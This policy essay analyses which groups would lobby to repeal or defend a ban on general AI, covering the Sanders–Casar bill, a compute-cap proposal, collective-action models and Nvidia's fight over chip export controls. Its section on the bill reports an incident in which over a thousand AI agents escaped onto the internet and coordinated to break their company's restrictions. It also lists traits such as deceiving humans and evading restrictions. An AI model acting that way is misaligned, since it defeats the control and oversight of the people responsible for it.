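# Interest groups that would press to lift a ban on general AI

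## What a ban would forbid and who would bear its costs

A general-AI ban would make it illegal to build or run AI systems that can do many kinds of work at or above the human level and carry out long tasks autonomously, choosing the steps themselves. Narrow tools, which do one limited job such as finding fractures in X-rays or flagging suspicious card payments, would stay legal. No such ban is in force, but two members of the US Congress have proposed something close to one, lawmakers in Britain have called for one, and researchers have begun to work out how governments could enforce it.

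Some groups would lose money, power or hope under a ban and would have reason to press for its repeal. They are the lifting side, and those who would gain from the ban and press to keep it are the defending side. Who ends up on which side depends a good deal on the wording of the law. The line between narrow and general AI is hard to write into law because many products that do a single job run on a general model. The law needs a test that an inspector or a court can apply. Of the two designs below, the first tests what a system can do, and the second tests how much computing power went into making it.

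### A ban on abilities

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited as a reason a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

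*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, counts a system as superintelligence if it has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill text seems to set a higher bar for the first test. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that merely equals a capable person would therefore meet the summary's definition but might escape the bill's. The difference could matter for products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats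 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted the company's president as saying that it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

The bill's clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, probably reaches further than either definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or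 biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Reason argues that this clause would outlaw today's leading models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which describes current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The argument is hard to fault as a reading of the words, though a court or regulator might read the list more narrowly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could still take the strongest general systems off the market.

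Alongside the permanent ban, the bill sets a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. Opponents of the bill who denied the new department money or staff would prolong the pause, so a developer that wanted to get back to work would have reason to lobby for the regulator's budget.

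People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. Criminal liability would cover both reckless and deliberate violations.

The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, which had struggled to agree even on milder rules. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would prohibit only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

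### A cap on training

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies risks from advanced AI, bases his proposed regime on the difference between training a model and running a finished one, which is called inference. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Governments can therefore find training sites far more easily than sites used only for inference.

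Under the regime, states would prohibit any training run above a set amount of computing power. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else. They would restrict research that helps people get round the cap, such as methods for spreading one training run over many scattered machines, and they would let rival states inspect all of this. Small training runs and runs in narrow, safe domains could continue.

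Inference on existing models could also continue, because Barnett believes those models are not "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that phrase broadly, to include systems that could directly cause catastrophic harm, systems that could substantially help to build such a system, and systems that someone could modify to do either. He holds that if such a model exists, governments must monitor inference too, down to small clusters.

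That assumption about existing models is already in doubt. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. A model that contributes that much to building its successors comes close to Barnett's second category, and may be in it. The half of his design that leaves users alone may therefore be harder to keep than it looks.

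Governments would also have to lower the cap over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. An ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. Restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but to the extent that they fail, the cap must keep falling, and each reduction would restrict developers whom the original cap didn't affect.

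### The losers under each design

The entries below follow from what each ban design forbids. They describe the kind of loss but not the amount of money, and neither Barnett nor the bill's sponsors give figures for it.

| Group | Loss under the Sanders–Casar bill | Loss under Barnett's regime | How many share it | Felt now or hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Sales for training advanced systems, and for running any model with a listed trait | Sales for large training runs, and to buyers outside monitored sites | A handful of firms | Now, plus expected growth |
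| Cloud providers | Rent from training and from prohibited models; stranded data centres | Rent from large training runs; the cost of monitoring | A few very large firms and many small ones | Now, plus expected growth |
| AI developers and investors | Current products with a listed trait; money sunk in their successors | Money sunk in larger successors; current products stay on sale | A few leading developers; many investors, some with very large stakes | Now for products and sunk money; hoped for as to later profits |
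| Would-be entrants | A forgone market, or one that requires a charter | A forgone market above the cap | Unknown; some do not exist yet | Hoped for |
| Governments seeking an advantage | Military and economic lead, which the US gives up first | Military and economic lead, which rivals give up together | A few states, chiefly the US and China | Mostly hoped for |
| Patients and other future beneficiaries | Health and other gains that stronger systems might bring | The same, minus whatever existing models can still deliver | Very many people, most of them unaware of it | Hoped for |
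| Present users | Tools they rely on, if those tools show a listed trait | None at first; access, if controls spread to inference | Very many people and firms, most with a modest stake | Now |

The groups in the first three rows are small and rich, which makes them easier to organise, for reasons that collective-action theory spells out. They would not necessarily fight both designs equally hard. Under Barnett's regime a developer that already owned a strong model could go on selling it, and no newcomer could lawfully train a much better one. The cap would destroy the growth that investors have paid for and would protect the existing business at the same time. Something similar holds for the largest cloud companies. Chips would flow to big monitored sites, and customers who could no longer run their own large clusters would have to rent. (Cloud companies also face a more direct threat in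 the data-centre moratorium bill that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, made public in March 2026.)

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby readily against restraint. He argues that their leaders rose partly because they believe in advanced AI, and that they see enormous personal rewards in building it. He also expects the companies to use their own systems to persuade people, citing a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He is probably right about the leading developers, whose valuations depend on the next model. Firms that earn their money by hosting and running existing models have more room to compromise on a cap that does not restrict inference.

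Governments that see AI as a race would lose most from a ban that binds them alone. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the US to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would take effect without waiting for them. According to Casar, some critics, including people in the tech industry, objected to this. Barnett's regime would require rivals to give up the race together and let each other inspect their sites, which major powers may refuse, especially for military data centres. He lists such refusal as a risk to political feasibility, along with leaders' unwillingness to punish violations and the spread of AI development to more countries. As a precedent for intrusive inspection, he cites the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union monitored each other's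 nuclear sites despite deep distrust. States that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, which would leave them with a motive and the means to break out of it.

### Losses felt now and losses only hoped for

Someone who uses a general AI system at work every day knows what she would lose under a ban. A patient whose disease some future system might cure may have far more to lose, but can't know whether or when the cure would have come, or whether a narrow tool would have found it anyway.

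For this reason, the precursor clause may provoke more political opposition than any other part of the Sanders–Casar bill. Read literally, it adds current users to the bill's opponents, including businesses that have reorganised their work around a prohibited model. A ban on future systems alone would not take away anything people already use. Its opponents would mainly be companies and investors, who would have to persuade everyone else to oppose it too. Barnett expects them to try by promising benefits from systems that do not yet exist. Medical cures are an obvious thing to promise, even when they are speculative, because there are already patients who need them.

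A ban that covered only future systems would still hurt some investors at once. They have put money into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and they would have to record a loss on a half-built site that year even if the system it was meant to train existed only as a plan.

The timing of a ban also affects how much opposition it meets. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, the visible losses from restricting it grow, and Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse. He classes company influence as reversible, but says each makes the other worse. On his account, an early ban would create fewer immediate losers than a later one. It is less certain how opposition would change after the ban took effect. Users would probably be angriest in the first months and then adapt as they found passable substitutes, while companies that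 saw a closed market would have no such reason to lose interest.

A ban on future systems can also turn into a ban on present ones. If someone trains a dangerous model despite the cap, controls must extend to inference. If states stop trusting each other's monitoring, the last resort in Barnett's scheme is to switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would also end the economic benefits of running existing models, giving users who had accepted the original law a reason to oppose it.

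### Who would defend a ban

The worried public is the largest group with an interest in keeping a ban, and the least organised. Safety groups do much of the organising on its behalf. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that one of them, ControlAI, says it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like the one under discussion in Britain. Such groups do not all want the same law. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but withheld his endorsement of their bill and asked for a "more measured approach". The bill also has some support inside the companies that would lose most. Fortune names a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among its backers.

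Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI are likely to support a ban, but how much it would help them depends on its design. Barnett's cap leaves existing models running, so it would protect people whose jobs only a future system could take but do little for a translator or programmer whose work those models already do. The Sanders–Casar bill might help the latter more, but in doing so it would anger people who use the same models.

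Companies that sell narrow tools, such as the maker of X-ray software, could gain from either law, since a general system that can do their one job and many others is a dangerous competitor. But a company whose product runs on someone else's general model could lose its supplier under the precursor clause, which would give it a reason to press to lift the ban.

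## What collective-action theory predicts

Theories of lobbying give little weight to the fact that people who worry about AI vastly outnumber the companies that would lose money from a ban. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote an early version of the reasoning from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one man. Pareto expected the one man to push hard for the measure and the thousand to resist weakly, so the one man would probably win. Giberson, in *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, tentatively credits the idea to E. E. Schattschneider, who found in his 1935 book on the US tariff revision of 1929–30 that interests for and against the tariff were roughly equal, but that there was almost no organised pressure against it.

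Political scientists now call the one man's interest concentrated, meaning that few parties share the gain or loss and each has much at stake. The thousand have a diffuse interest, meaning that many people share it and each has little at stake. Pareto's example doesn't explain why the thousand don't act together.

### Free riding and the small group

In the standard account, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argues that a large group of self-interested people will fail to act even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Suppose that keeping a ban on general AI is worth $500 to each of 200 million people, and that a campaign to keep it asks each of them for $50. If the campaign succeeds without her money, a citizen who gives nothing gets the $500 benefit and keeps her $50. If it fails, her $50 would almost certainly not have saved it. Either way,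 she does better to keep her money, and so does everyone else, a problem known as free riding.

A small group can escape the problem if one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. Suppose five firms would each gain $10 billion from the end of a ban, $50 billion in total, and a campaign to end it costs $1 billion. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $9 billion ahead. Olson's condition is that a member's share of the group's gain (here one fifth) must be larger than the cost divided by the group's gain (here one fiftieth). A citizen's share is one 200-millionth, so she would pay for the ban's defence by herself only if it cost less than $500.

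Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the lobbying alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, and they may or may not reach an agreement. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices if one member doesn't contribute. It also has to spend more on finding its members and getting them to agree before any lobbying begins.

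Even a privileged group lobbies far less than would be best for the group as a whole, because each of the five firms counts only its own fifth of the benefit when deciding how much to spend. The member with the most at stake also tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If one AI developer stood to lose far more from a ban than its rivals, it would probably pay most of the cost of lobbying for a repeal that helped them all.

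Latent groups sometimes organise because of what Olson calls "selective incentives", which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. American farmers who joined their county Farm Bureau got priority for a government adviser's time, and unions could make membership a condition of employment. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that people joined for other reasons. Workers afraid of AI could become a political force this way without having to solve the free-rider problem again. In *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson adds that those who would profit from entering a closed industry almost always lack such incentives. A firm that would start selling general AI only once a ban ended has no trade body to join and may not exist yet.

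Businesses fit the theory well. Olson cites a count by Schattschneider in which 153 of 421 American trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. In Olson's account, single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes because they are usually the only organised force on the question. Business as a whole, however, is a latent group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A ban on general AI could easily become a national question that also draws in unions and other large organisations. Firms would still get a hearing because they organise well, but these other groups would get one too.

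*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) objects that in politics a larger group is often better placed. A tax loophole may take the same lobbying whether it serves one company or a thousand, so extra beneficiaries cost the campaigners nothing. A group needs a "critical mass" of people who care a great deal and can afford to act. If one person in 100 would pay the whole cost, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a person, a group of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly has one.

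Olson partly conceded this in a footnote, where he allowed that a large group might get a little of what it wanted if one member gained enough to pay for it. He thought such cases were rare, because what large groups want usually costs too much. Oliver and Marwell agree that size doesn't help when the cost is more than anyone will pay. The dispute is therefore about whether a few members will pay enough. A public of 200 million surely includes some rich people who fear advanced AI, and a safety group needs only a few of them. They may also give more than their personal gain from a ban would justify, because Oliver and Marwell count altruism and moral conviction among the things that can raise a contribution. It is much less certain that a few donors could match an industry with tens of billions at stake.

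### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson explains who organises. The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson considered the winners and losers together. His book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) distinguishes four combinations of the two. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book, sets them out, and the right-hand column below applies them to a general-AI ban.

| Gains from the change | Costs of the change | Wilson's name | Example |
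|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Banning tools that millions use, where few firms have much at stake |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Passing a ban that AI companies oppose |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Repealing a ban that only the general public wants to keep |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Repealing a ban that protects the makers of narrow tools |

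Gustavsson (1980) notes in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classifies changes in policy, so passing a ban and repealing it fall in different rows. The companies that lose from the ban gain from its repeal.

Passing a ban looks much like passing an environmental law. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes clean air as a small benefit to each of many disorganised people, provided at a heavy cost to relatively few companies. Such laws do pass. Wilson named this kind of politics after the political entrepreneur, someone willing to speak for the unorganised, which is usually easier after a shocking event. Sanders and Casar, who cited the July incident at OpenAI when they announced their bill, fit this description closely.

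Repeal would be easier if the defending side consisted only of the public. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a textbook on political analysis, ranks client politics as the most favourable setting for a policy change, with interest-group politics next and the other two well behind. The chapter acknowledges that this ranking is based on observation and common sense, since nobody has good data on the odds. Still, the ranking helps explain why the makers of narrow tools matter. They have a business to lose and are few enough to organise, so their presence moves repeal from client politics to interest-group politics.

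They would also give the public's defenders an awkward ally. R Street, an American think tank, applies to AI the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the smugglers who profited from bans on selling alcohol and the churchgoers who supported the bans on principle. It warns that such coalitions produce rules that favour established firms. The warning is reasonable, but the coalition could make a ban last longer, because it would combine the firms' money with the safety groups' argument, which voters will listen to.

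Wilson's scheme works less well when the winners and losers are unknown. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that this happens often, and it would certainly happen with general AI. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* also objects that politics itself influences who bears the costs of a policy, so the chapter sorts issues by which side has organised. Future victims of gun violence, one of its examples, cannot easily organise because they don't yet know who they are. People who would one day owe their lives to a drug found by general AI are in the same position. Politicians may still look after an unorganised group if they expect voters to care at the next election, and then the public can win without much of a lobby.

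### A lobbying contest in numbers

Economists often turn these arguments into probabilities by modeling a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. Esteban and Ray use this model to test Olson's claim about group size.

In a hypothetical example, a ban costs five firms $50 billion, or $10 billion each, and benefits 200 million people by $100 billion, or $500 each. The ban's supporters therefore gain twice as much as its opponents lose.

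If the lifting side puts in total effort E and the defending side puts in D, the lifting side wins with probability E/(E + D). One more unit of effort from the lifting side raises that probability by D/(E + D)², and one more unit from the defenders raises theirs by E/(E + D)². Each member of either side considers only their own stake, takes everyone else's effort as given, and adds effort until the burden of one more unit equals its expected benefit to them.

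Suppose first that every unit costs the same amount, c, however much a member has already done. A firm and a citizen would then stop where:

$10 billion × D/(E + D)² = c

$500 × E/(E + D)² = c

Both left-hand sides equal c, so $10 billion × D = $500 × E, and E/D is 20 million. The firms therefore lose about one contest in 20 million. The odds depend only on the per-member stake, which is what one firm or one citizen stands to gain or lose. The number of members and the total stakes on each side don't matter, so two billion citizens with $500 each would do no better than 200 million.

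Winning also costs very little in this version. The two sides together spend about $500, because the firms have nobody to outspend. A small lobbying budget can therefore be a sign that an industry has no serious opponent.

Now add ten makers of narrow tools that share a gain of $20 billion from the ban, $2 billion each. They do all of the defending side's spending, because when another dollar is just worth spending for a firm with $2 billion at stake, it returns only a four-millionth of a dollar to a citizen with $500 at stake. The odds become 10 to 2, so the lifting side's chance falls to 10/12, or 83 per cent. Total spending rises to about $1.7 billion. The defenders still usually lose, although they have $120 billion at stake and their opponents have $50 billion.

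Organisation would help the ten firms more than extra members would. If they could bind themselves to act as one, through a trade association with real power over its members, they would have a single stake of $20 billion against rivals that each acted only on their own $10 billion. The lifting side's chance would fall to one third. If the five firms on the lifting side also united, the stakes would be $50 billion against $20 billion and their chance would rise to 71 per cent.

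The picture changes completely if effort grows more expensive as a member does more of it. Let each member's cost be half the square of its effort, so that the cost of the next unit is equal to the effort already made. A firm then chooses an effort of $10 billion × D/(E + D)², and a citizen chooses $500 × E/(E + D)². Adding up the members of each side gives:

E = $50 billion × D/(E + D)²

D = $100 billion × E/(E + D)²

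Dividing the first line by the second gives E/D = ½ × D/E, so (E/D)² = ½ and E/D is about 0.71. The odds now follow the square roots of the total stakes, and the firms win 41 per cent of the time.

Esteban and Ray explain the reversal. People in a large group each do less than people in a small one, but there are more of them. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra effort gets harder. If every unit of effort is equally hard, dividing the work gains nothing, and the members with the most at stake do it all. If each unit is harder than the last, the work is easiest when many people each do a little. The firms then have to make large efforts that get harder as they go, while each citizen makes only a small, easy one.

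Their measure is the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of the next unit rises when effort rises by one per cent. It is 0 in the first version above and 1 in the second. They prove that once it exceeds 1, larger groups win more often even if the prize is a fixed sum that the members must divide. Their groups differ only in size, but the same method works for unequal stakes, and gives these chances for the lifting side:

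| Elasticity of marginal cost | If a member doubles its effort, the next unit costs | 5 firms against the public | 5 firms against the public and 10 narrow-tool firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 99.5% | 70% |
| 1 | Twice as much | 41% | 39% |
| 2 | Four times as much | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The narrow-tool firms help the defending side a great deal in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom two. Against the public alone, the firms seeking to lift the ban go from almost certain to win to more likely to lose as the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1, with even odds at about 0.96. Because the prediction depends so heavily on a quantity nobody can observe directly, the theory is better for showing what to look for than for forecasting a result.

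A fight over general AI would set groups that can use money against people who give their time. Esteban and Ray expect the burden of contributing more to rise slowly for groups that can use money, particularly if they can borrow it, and steeply for people who give their time, since a day has only 24 hours.

But the version with rising costs probably overstates how well the public would do. In the 41 per cent case, the effort of all 200 million citizens costs them about $61 in total, far less than a cent each, while the five firms spend $1.2 billion. That can happen only if the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. In practice, people have to learn that a repeal bill exists and form a view of it, and somebody has to pay to set up an organisation. The rising-cost version fits best when citizens already have an opinion and can express it in a vote they were going to cast anyway.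 For an issue that few people follow, the constant-cost version is likely to be more accurate.

Both versions also leave out the status quo advantage, which helps whichever side wants to keep the existing rule. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* stresses that a proposal in the United States has to survive committees, two chambers, a possible veto and the courts, and that a defeat at any stage can stop it. If repeal needed four approvals and the lifting side had an independent 83 per cent chance of winning each, it would succeed about 47 per cent of the time. The ban would have had to overcome the same obstacles to pass, but once it was in force they would help its defenders.

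### Gainers who do not know it, and firms that adapt

The contest model assumes that everyone knows what they stand to gain or lose. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, drop that assumption to explain why governments often reject policies that economists consider efficient. They find a bias towards the status quo whenever some of the winners and losers cannot be identified beforehand.

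A vote on repealing an AI ban can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Forty of 100 voters know that repeal will bring them $3,000 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain $3,000 and 40 will lose $2,000, but none of them can tell which group they will be in. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose $333, which is reason enough for a rational voter to oppose repeal, even one who doesn't mind risk. Repeal fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 60 of the 100 voters better off and raised total income by $100,000. If it had passed, the 60 winners would have known who they were and voted to keep it.

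Before a ban, this bias probably works against it, because many of the people it would protect, such as those whose jobs a future system would have taken, can't be sure they are among them. Once the ban is law, repeal becomes the uncertain change, and the bias helps the ban's defenders. If repeal did pass, it might be hard to undo. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original article, argues that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to sustain it.

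Uncertainty about who will benefit can also help a reform pass. If 40 voters will gain $3,000 and 60 will lose $1,000, and nobody knows who is who, each expects to gain $600 and all 100 vote yes. If they had known, they would have rejected it by 60 to 40. This can happen when a few people gain a lot and many lose a little. The promise of a medical cure looks rather similar, since most people can imagine being the patient.

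Firms' stakes can also grow after a ban passes. Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris, in *Policy Persistence* (1999), point out that people often take steps to profit from a new policy, which makes it worth more to them, so they press harder to keep it. A company that builds a factory for narrow diagnostic software, on the understanding that no general system may compete with it, has more to lose from repeal than it had on the day the ban passed. If each of the ten narrow-tool firms in the constant-cost contest had $5 billion at stake instead of $2 billion, the lifting side's chance would drop from 83 to 67 per cent. At $10 billion each, the odds would be even.

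This kind of protection takes years to build up and depends on firms' confidence that the ban will last. A firm that expects repeal after the next election won't build the factory, so it won't become a determined defender of the ban. Adaptation may also shrink the group that wants the ban lifted, because a developer that had become a successful maker of narrow tools would have mixed feelings about letting general systems back in.

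Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud's *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) explains why governments so often prop up declining industries. In a growing industry, government favours raise profits, which attract new firms that compete the extra profits away, so existing firms have little reason to lobby for favours. In a declining industry, profits are too low to repay a newcomer's initial investment. Existing firms lobby harder there because they keep what they gain, up to the point where profits are high enough to attract newcomers.

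By this reasoning, a would-be entrant should contribute little to a repeal campaign, because repeal would open the market to all its rivals on the same day and its spending would benefit them too. Narrow-tool firms threatened by general AI, by contrast, would be defending profits they already have. The argument is weaker for today's leading developers. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so those that can might keep much of the profit after a repeal. They would have roughly the same reasons to lobby for repeal as an incumbent has to defend its market, at least while they still had the staff and money to return.

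### A race that a ban would run backwards

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Officials don't know at first what the right rules are, and they learn mainly by watching people use the technology. But as its use spreads, the industry grows and gains power to block new rules, so officials may learn which rules are right only after they can no longer adopt them.

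Callander treats wealth as one source of that power, along with the number of votes within an industry and its supply chain, the public's sympathy for its message, and whether its voters live in places that matter under the electoral rules. His main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. The chapter is a short essay with no formal model or original data, so it argues that the race exists but does not measure its speed.

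Callander is concerned with a growing industry, whereas a ban would shrink part of the AI industry. As developers lost revenue and laid off staff, they would have less to spend on politics and fewer employees who might vote on the issue. Time would then favour the ban's defenders, the reverse of the race Callander describes. A ban would be most vulnerable in its first few years, when developers still had money and narrow-tool firms had not yet adapted.

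Chipmakers and cloud companies would not shrink the way developers would. They could still supply ordinary computing and narrow tools, and under Barnett's training cap they could also run existing general models. They would keep much of their money, and their factories and data centres would still employ people in many electoral districts. But they would be less eager for repeal than the developers, because the ban would only limit their growth, whereas it would end the developers' core business and leave them short of funds.

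This resembles a remedy that Callander suggests, in which regulators would separate the parts of the industry with the most money from the parts with many jobs and an appealing message, so that no single firm has everything it needs for political power. A ban might do some of that by accident, but it could not stop the parts from working together. A chipmaker could pay for a campaign and let a start-up or a patients' group be its public face.

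Even the collapse of the developers would not be enough to make the ban safe. In the constant-cost contest, suppose the developers had no money left and the largest remaining stake on the lifting side was a chipmaker's $4 billion. Against narrow-tool firms with $2 billion each at stake, the chance of repeal would still be 67 per cent, and it would fall below one half only if the chipmaker had less to gain from repeal than a single narrow-tool firm had to lose. Growth in permitted work might bring that about by making chipmakers content with their existing business, but it might also leave them with more cash and factories, and a clearer idea of what they could sell if the law changed.

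The ban would slow officials' learning as well as the industry. If people learn about general AI mainly by using it, a government would know little more about its dangers after ten years than when the ban began, unless other countries had gone ahead. Each side could cite the lack of evidence in support of its own case. Groups seeking to lift the ban would ask for a limited trial, and officials who wanted to learn something would find that hard to refuse.

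Companies already in the market could benefit from a limited trial. Callander argues that the first firms in a market also gain political influence first, and that they use it to obtain standards that suit their own technology and hold back later rivals. Under Barnett's cap, today's developers could survive on their existing models and ask for an exemption whose conditions only they could meet. They might prefer that to full repeal, which would open the market to everyone.

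Callander proposes protecting rules from this sort of pressure by putting an independent agency in charge of them, preferably one that exists before the industry has grown strong. The US Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, would then make it hard for legislators to overrule the agency. Callander recognises that an industry can capture its regulator. Under a ban, chip and cloud firms would be best placed to do so, because they would deal with the agency every week over the work it still allowed.

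## Chipmakers: Nvidia and US export controls, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the world's largest maker of advanced AI chips, has had the most to lose. The limits amount to a partial ban, since they bar sales of certain chips to one large market but leave them legal elsewhere. A president can change most of the rules without Congress. A ban on general AI would also apply to customers in the United States, and if Congress passed it, only Congress could repeal it. Nvidia's campaign against the export limits therefore shows more about how a chipmaker would fight such a ban than about whether the chipmaker would win.

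### Slower chips for China

The Biden administration's first controls set performance limits and required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded them. Nvidia designed slower versions of its best chips that stayed just under the limits. When the government tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those chips too, Nvidia released the H20, which complied with the new rules. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a trade lawyer's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "innovation in reverse". A cap on training would give AI developers a similar incentive, and they could train each model with just under the legal number of operations.

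Nvidia had less need to lobby while it could meet the export controls by redesigning its chips. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money on government, reports that the company had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had mainly affected China, but this rule threatened Nvidia's sales in most of the world. A few close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced severe limits, and China and Russia could buy none. According to CSIS, the rule also aimed to keep at least half of the companies' AI chips for users in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew it before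 the 15 May compliance date, citing the harm to American chipmakers.

The same administration had stopped sales of the H20 only a month earlier by requiring a licence. The Decoder reports that Nvidia had revenue of $44.1 billion in that quarter, including $4.6 billion from the H20, and missed out on another $2.5 billion in planned H20 shipments. Without the stop, the chip would have brought in about 15 per cent of the company's revenue. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising a company filing, reports that Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments for which it no longer had a market.

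Nvidia spent close to $1 million on lobbying in three months, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, and within days the administration said it would license the H20 again. In August it made the licences conditional on the government receiving 15 per cent of the revenue. Political economists call a payment that buys off opposition a side payment, and this one would have gone to the government that had imposed the restriction.

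By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from sales under the licences, roughly 1 per cent of what the H20 had earned in its last quarter of normal sales. The US government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million. By then, Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the chip.

In December Trump went further, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China if the United States received a 25 per cent share, as MeriTalk reports. By May 2026 the government had approved licences for some Chinese buyers, but Huang said in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* that the company's forecast included nothing from China. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there. It had won two major reversals from the US government in about a year and a half, but neither had restored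 its Chinese market.

### The GAIN AI Act splits the industry

Congress itself had also tried to restrict sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Its co-sponsors ranged from the Republican Tom Cotton to the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales* notes. The act applied to licences for selling advanced chips to China and about two dozen other places. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) explains that the seller would have to certify that it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and could not foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months.

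The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House version had no similar provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the act in the final bill.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, wanted the act to pass. It would have given them priority over Chinese competitors for chips, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. AI safety advocates and the members of Congress most hostile to China also supported the act, while the White House sided with Nvidia against it.

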